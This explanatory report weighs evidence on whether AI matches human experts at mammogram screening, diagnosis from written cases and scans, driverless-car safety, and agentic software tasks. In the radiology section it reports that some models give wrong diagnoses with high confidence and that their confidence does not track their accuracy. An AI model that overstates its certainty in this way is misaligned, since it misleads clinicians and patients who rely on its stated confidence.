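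Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports detection rates of only about 70% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. The missed cancers include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Programmes can't count missed cancers at the time of screening, so the number of interval cancers is one of the best available measures of how many they miss.

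### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

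The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results on interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). False alarms are calculated by subtracting cancers from recalls.

| | With AI | Without AI |
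|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomized trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group had more cancers to find.

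The result for interval cancers is less certain. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase them by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless attributed the difference to AI.

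The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round, when they would have been harder to treat. Others may be cancers that would never have caused any harm (overdiagnosis), so finding them led to unnecessary treatment. A few may be due to chance.

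The improvement in sensitivity doesn't settle this, because the trial calculated it only from cancers found at screening or between screenings. A slow-growing cancer that caused no symptoms before the next round counted as a success if radiologists with AI found it, but not as a miss if standard reading overlooked it. Counting the cancers found at the next screening would help, because fewer should remain in the AI group if AI had found many of them early.

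There is some reason to think the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical AI trials.

The trial also tested an old version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The update therefore made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss.

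### The German study

The PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues followed about 462,000 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. The radiologists decided for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers did.

The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert came only after the radiologist had made a decision, so it could not influence their first impression.

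After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, though this difference could be due to chance.

The adjustment changed the results considerably. Before it, the recall rate was higher with AI than without (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), and the difference in cancers detected was smaller (6.4 compared with 6.0). Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom feature. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by giving most weight to examinations that were about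 equally likely to be read with or without AI, given their readers and the software's tag.

PRAIM tested its correction by looking for an effect where there should have been none. It found a difference of only 0.8% and took this as a sign that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. PRAIM supports MASAI's finding, but it would be weaker evidence on its own.

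Overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in the German study, PRAIM, than in MASAI. PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. In MASAI, 70% of the extra cancers were invasive.

PRAIM also shows what might happen if radiologists skipped the examinations that AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women after reading these examinations, and 20 of them had cancer. Skipping these examinations would have avoided 1,885 false alarms but missed 20 cancers, or about one missed cancer for every 94 false alarms avoided. Radiologists would also have read 57% fewer examinations, and the team estimated that screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard reading. Whether this would be better depends on how much worse a missed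 cancer is than a false alarm, and on whether radiologists could use the time saved to find other cancers.

Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts from the safety net, and 204 of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of the mammograms anyway.

### AI without a doctor

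Neither study measured how well AI reads mammograms on its own. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested this using Google's software and about 116,000 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. It compared the software's readings with those of the first radiologist or other trained reader to see each mammogram, and used 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer.

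The AI found 54.1% of the cancers and the first reader found 43.7%. Both figures are much lower than those in MASAI because cancers found at the next screening, three years later, count as misses. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. For every 1,000 women, it found about 1.8 more cancers and raised about nine more false alarms, or five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. The AI is therefore better than a single human reader if missing a cancer is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

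When Kelly and colleagues then ran the software at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect any woman's care, it flagged far more women for recall than its results on past scans had suggested. They had set its cutoff using mammograms from 2016, but by 2023 the scans and patients had changed. At one screening service the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. A new cutoff reduced the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%, which were still higher than the human readers' rates.

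AI has made decisions without a specialist in at least one prospective trial. According to Sánchez, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes was tested on 900 people. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US medicines regulator. The trial compared the system with those fixed targets, so it shows the AI was good enough for the purpose but not that it was better than an eye doctor.

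In colonoscopy, as in breast screening, the evidence is about doctors who use AI. Software analyzes the camera image during the procedure and marks possible growths. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra growths in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

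### Diagnosing from written notes

Language models can attempt a much wider range of diagnoses, but most of the evidence about them comes from written cases. The leading study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), consisted of six experiments, mostly with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

In one experiment, the model listed possible diagnoses for 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them. The model might have seen some of these cases during training, but it did only slightly worse on those published after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% for earlier cases), and that difference could be due to chance.

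Another experiment tested decisions about what to do next for five patients. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who had used ordinary reference material on the same test in an earlier study. Five patients are too few to represent the decisions that doctors make. On six older, unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

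The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. A later model, o1, and two senior doctors each read the same text at three points in the patient's visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them and could rarely tell which came from AI. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each doctor included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

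| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two patients. The model therefore did best relative to the doctors when the least information was available. But two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and the graders agreed on the quality score only 54% of the time.

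An earlier draft, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), called these abilities "superhuman". The published title dropped the word, but several experts thought the publicity still went too far. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected that the emergency experiment tested written second opinions, not real-time decisions or patient management. An emergency doctor also has to examine patients, decide who needs treatment first and take responsibility for the outcome.

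The test used only text, which is a good reason not to conclude that AI could run an emergency department. This limit doesn't explain the model's lead, since the doctors had the same text, although a text-only test still puts doctors at a disadvantage. Staff also had to question and examine each patient and write the notes before there was any text to read, so the model's score depends partly on their work.

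Diagnosis is also only one measure of an emergency doctor's work. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often concern where to send a patient and what to do immediately. A doctor who names the wrong illness but admits the patient to intensive care in time may do no harm. In a separate experiment on 18 written cases, the team found no significant difference between the model and the doctors in how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses (illnesses too dangerous to overlook) they listed. With so few cases, a real difference could have gone undetected.

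Wei Xing, another of the experts, noted that the study does not show which patients the model gets wrong. If its errors were concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English, the model could be unreliable for them despite a good average.

### Asking questions and ordering tests

Real patients don't arrive with complete notes, so a newer evaluation makes both doctors and AI systems gather information. They start with a short description of a patient, then choose which questions to ask and which medical tests to order before making a diagnosis. Microsoft used this evaluation to compare doctors with MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents suggest diagnoses, debate conflicting evidence and choose tests.

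International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%, which reduced the AI's lead from 47 points to 34. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a test made up of them probably exaggerates the gap in an ordinary clinic.

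The result also depends on which doctors are tested and what help they can use. According to the Ukrainian outlet PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, the doctors worked alone, and Microsoft tested no specialists or teams. A generalist with a puzzling case would normally consult a colleague. Access to reference works and the internet raised the doctors' score on the journal cases from 22% to 36%.

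Specialists may do better against AI in their own field. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models and doctors on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models did at least as well as the doctors on questions of fact, and two models got every matching question right. But on questions about particular patients, the best model's accuracy was up to 25 percentage points below that of a chief physician. One senior doctor's results can't show how specialists in general would do, but they are a reason not to assume Microsoft's result applies to specialists.

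### Did 21 models fail at diagnosis?

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study in *JAMA Network Open*, seems to contradict these results. It tested 21 models on 29 written cases from a medical manual. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, all the models failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

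The failure rate is so high partly because the scoring gave no partial credit. Models had to select every correct option from a list, and missing even one or including a wrong one counted as a failure.

Suppose a question has ten options and a model has an 85% chance of judging each one correctly. On average it judges 8.5 of them correctly, but its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. If any mistake counts as failing the question, the model fails about 80% of the time, and a doctor with a 90% chance of judging each option correctly fails about 65% of the time. Someone who saw only these failure rates might think both were very bad at diagnosis.

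The study's other results are consistent with this explanation. Overall accuracy, which allowed partial credit, averaged between 81% and 90% depending on the model. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on lists of possible diagnoses than on final diagnoses. This is a weakness, but a much smaller one than the headline suggests. Every mistake also counts equally toward the failure rate, although leaving out a heart attack is far more dangerous than adding an unlikely infection.

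Rao and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*) found that models did worst early in a case, while Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*) found that o1's lead over doctors was greatest when the patient arrived. Differences in scoring help explain this. In Brodeur's study, a list that contained the right diagnosis could get full marks even if it also contained several wrong ones. In Rao's study, one wrong option was enough to fail. A model that lists too many possibilities would therefore do well in Brodeur's study and badly in Rao's.

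Rao and colleagues also turned off the models' optional reasoning settings, so their results may understate what a user could get from the same models. The paper says that the study was not designed to compare AI with people, but its senior author, Marc Succi, said in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that the models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can." The study provides no evidence for this comparison, because it tested no doctors and nobody knows how often they would have failed under the same rules.

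### Hard scans and confident mistakes

Reading difficult scans has been one of AI's weaker areas, though it is improving fast. Radiology's Last Exam, a test that began in September 2025, started with 50 hard cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly and trainees 45%, while the best AI model managed 30%. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% by November. The team deliberately chose complex cases, so this score doesn't measure how accurately the model would read a hospital's ordinary scans.

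The 2026 version has 200 cases and covers 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also depends on confidence, which models and radiologists rate from 0 to 4 for each answer. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

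Suppose a confident diagnosis earns ten points if it is right and loses ten if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Two readers each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence. The first is just as confident about the other 100 and gets them all wrong. The second says "I don't know" to 60 and is confidently wrong about 40. The first reader scores zero and the second scores 600, even though both diagnosed the same number of cases correctly.

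The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of a possible 2,000. The radiologists scored 988.7, still under half the maximum, so these cases were hard for them too. The research team said that several models would have done much better if they had more often declined to answer. Models built for medicine tended to answer nearly everything, often wrongly and with high confidence.

The scoring assumes that a confident error does as much harm as a confident correct answer does good, so a fully confident answer is worth giving whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital might want a much higher threshold for a diagnosis that leads to surgery, which would make overconfident models score even worse. Declining to answer can also harm a patient who has no access to a radiologist, but the scoring gives it a zero rather than a penalty.

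A hospital could send a model's less certain cases to a radiologist, but The Decoder reports that confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy for several leading models. Radiologists also did better than Gemini 3 on the clearest of the chest X-rays discussed earlier.

### Which tasks favour AI?

The table gives the most reasonable reading of the evidence for each task.

| Task | Type of evidence | Who does better |
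|---|---|---|
| Reading screening mammograms | Randomised trial | Radiologists with AI, compared with radiologists alone |
| Finding growths during colonoscopy | Randomised trials | Doctors with AI, compared with doctors alone |
| Reading a mammogram alone | Past scans | AI, if a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm |
| Diagnosing from written information | Written cases and past records | AI, compared with generalists |
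| Prenatal diagnosis | Written exam | A senior specialist |
| Listing dangerous illnesses | 18 written cases | Neither, though the test was small |
| Diagnosing difficult scans | 200 selected cases | Radiologists, mainly because they make fewer confident errors |
| Examining and treating patients | No direct comparison | Unknown |

The result for difficult scans is the most likely to change soon. In about a year, the best models went from far behind trainees to nearly level with experts, though on different sets of cases. More accurate models may still not overtake the radiologists if they remain overconfident.

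The largest gap in the evidence is between written cases and patients. The only randomised trial of AI support for open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found in searches in July and August 2026 used written cases. Microsoft plans to test its system in real care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues ran their emergency experiment. For breast screening, further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. They could show whether the Swedish results hold with other radiologists and patients.

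## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they also reduce deaths. Other companies publish too little data for anyone to work out how often their cars crash.

Driving is easier to assess than ethics review or bail decisions because it is usually clear whether someone was injured. Researchers can also divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers, although the right human rate is hard to find.

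### Matching crashes and miles

American companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report much less. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and a larger share of crashes that only damage property. Comparing every bump of a driverless car with police reports of human drivers' crashes would therefore make the driverless car look much worse than it is.

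A fair comparison must also match the conditions in which humans and driverless cars drive. Waymo's taxis drive mostly in cities, and crashes are more common in dense districts than in quiet ones. Waymo's published comparisons leave out freeways, where it has driven little. The cities it serves get almost no snow, so the results don't show how its cars would handle a northern winter.

Comparisons can also mislead when they confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless-car company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If an analyst used 1.9 instead, a driverless fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about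 75% more dangerous.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons, using the company's crash reports to NHTSA, its mileage records and police data on human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found that Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with a reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. The injury result was based on only about four Waymo crashes. A second paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

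By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The 95% intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human crash rate.

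| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80% while the mileage has grown 38-fold. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

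With this much mileage, errors in the estimated human crash rate matter more than chance. Waymo adjusts that rate by adding the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported and by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. That adjustment relies on a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't apply it to serious injuries or airbag crashes, so those results may understate its advantage. However, if the company can't get the police report on a crash in time, it lists the severity as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes could be too low.

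Waymo's cars often travel empty, which could also bias the comparison because there are fewer people in them to hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

### Checks by insurers

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, handled unreported crashes differently from analyses that add them to the human total. They read the reports on 977 incidents involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, weren't on public roads or happened while a person was driving. They judged that people would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736.

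Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The judgments were subjective, but the team counted doubtful cases against Waymo. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IIHS released it in July 2026. It also isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage figures and the companies wrote the crash reports.

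The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| | Humans, by Waymo's method | Waymo | Reduction | Humans, by IIHS's method | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 1.33 | 0.25 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 1.73 | 0.39 | 77% |
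| All areas studied | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times as high as IIHS's. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo's figure is weighted towards the busy districts where its taxis drive, while IIHS's covers the whole urban area. Waymo's method seems closer to the right comparison, but its result depends more on modelling.

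Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is lower than that of human drivers regardless of the method used. It is 47% lower even when Waymo's higher rate for its own cars (0.67) is compared with IIHS's lower rate for human drivers (1.27), which is unfair to Waymo.

IIHS found a much smaller difference in San Francisco for crashes of all severities, with Waymo's rate only 35% below the human rate. Police records may understate the human rate there. More than half of the recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco are never reported to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from just two Waymo crashes.

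Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo, published in 2024, that compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from similar postcodes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These results are useful because an insurer has a financial interest in counting claims correctly, but Waymo took part in the research. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an association of American insurers still wants better data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently.

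### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can go a long way without one. A report by RAND, an American research institute, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate, its chance of driving m hundred million miles without a death is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09m)

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a fleet that does this has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than theirs. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety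 Update* (2026), and at that rate it covers the distance in about 16 months.

It takes longer to show that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers if the improvement is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43.6. The fleet's total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 6.6 (the square root of 43.6), so the gap of 10.9 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* argues that this kind of calculation is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes. It is better then to calculate the chance of each possible count directly.

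Waymo's cars have driven more than 275 million miles. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving them by late August 2026. In two, human drivers hit empty Waymo cars from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck an empty Waymo. The third was probably the Dallas crash described in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

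To judge this record, we need to count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, as in the earlier comparisons, and use the local rate for human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time. If we leave out the Dallas crash, because Dallas isn't one of the five cities in the mileage total, the chance of two or fewer is about 6%. Waymo's record is encouraging, but luck could explain it. One fatal crash or none would have been good evidence that Waymo was safer.

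The Waymo cars weren't at fault in any of the three crashes, but leaving these out is fair only if the human rate also leaves out crashes that weren't the human driver's fault. If human drivers would have been at fault in half of the six expected crashes, Waymo's zero should be compared with three. The chance of having none would then be about 5%, which is stronger evidence in Waymo's favour, though the figure of half is only a guess.

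Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. In its own simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulations are weaker evidence than real driving, but Waymo has a large reduction in serious injuries on real roads, so it probably reduces deaths too, at least on city streets.

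### The average driver or a careful one?

The human rate in these comparisons includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That makes sense for a city considering what will happen if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a stricter comparison that excludes impaired and distracted drivers.

There is no good crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Suppose people drive 10% of their miles while drunk, drowsy or distracted, and have half of their injury crashes during those miles. Their injury crash rate over the other 90% would be about 2.1 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower. For sober, attentive drivers to match Waymo, 84% of injury crashes would have to happen during the drunk, drowsy or distracted miles.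 This seems unlikely, since careful drivers also get hit by careless ones.

The age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's safety advantage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing vehicles full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The larger insurance study tested part of this objection by comparing Waymo with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Automatic braking also mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, whereas Waymo's largest reductions include crashes at intersections.

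### School buses

Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still drive in ways that would make a human driver lose their licence. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's taxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and their stop signs out. The taxis sometimes slowed or stopped before passing, according to UA.News' *NHTSA probes 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety*. After NHTSA investigated, Waymo issued a recall in late 2025, updating the software on its whole fleet.

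Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency has opened a further inquiry into whether the recall worked, because most of the recorded incidents happened after the update. Those later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show that it had no effect, since Waymo's fleet has been growing. If a fleet had 20 violations in 5 million miles before an update and 25 in the next 10 million, most would have happened after the update even though the rate had fallen from 4 to 2.5 per million miles.

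People also drive past stopped school buses, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both human drivers and Waymo's cars. But a person who gets a ticket can learn from it, and other drivers don't share that person's mistake. Waymo's cars run the same software, so any of them may repeat a mistake until engineers fix the software.

Crash rates don't capture this kind of danger, because they don't count a car that passes a bus without hitting a child. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. That is a good reason to examine individual incidents as well as averages. NHTSA is investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate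 federal agency, is investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

### Other companies and other places

Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its full driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often each company's cars crash.

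Limited evidence about Cruise, a Waymo rival owned by General Motors, suggests that safety can differ a great deal between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had reported to Californian regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise's rate was uncertain because the data covered less than a million of its driverless miles. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

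The safety of systems that require a driver to supervise them, such as Ford's BlueCruise, depends on whether a bored person notices a problem in time. Waymo's driverless record doesn't measure this.

Even Waymo's figures cover a whole service rather than the driving software alone. The company maps a city and tests there before it opens to passengers, and its cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations. A private car running the same software without the maps or the staff couldn't be expected to have the same crash rate. Waymo's cars will also face new conditions as the service expands to new cities. The company planned to open by the end of 2026 in Denver, where its cars will have to drive in snow.

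Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its miles by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. They had to read hundreds of crash reports to produce results that run only through 2024, and they think this method will be unsustainable as fleets grow. With standard data on both crashes and miles, researchers could compare a new company or city with human drivers almost immediately.

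## Are AI agents as dependable as skilled people at software and office work?

On software tasks with clear right answers, the best AI agents now usually do at least as well as skilled people. They do worse when a task takes judgment, and an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. People may be inconsistent too, but researchers have rarely tested this by giving them the same task repeatedly. On the job, people also check their work and ask for help, so many of their errors never reach a customer.

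Nobody counts errors in office work the way regulators count car crashes, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the non-profit METR calculates it in three steps:

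1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't need two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

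*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

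Estimates of the longest horizons are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Long tasks are also expensive to test on people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

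A time horizon also doesn't show how dependable the people were, because METR uses only their successful attempts to set a task's length. If half the testers gave up on a task and the rest took eight hours, it would still count as an eight-hour task. An agent that completed it half the time would be as dependable as those testers, but much less dependable than a group who all succeeded in eight hours. Its time horizon would be the same in either case.

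### What if half the time isn't enough?

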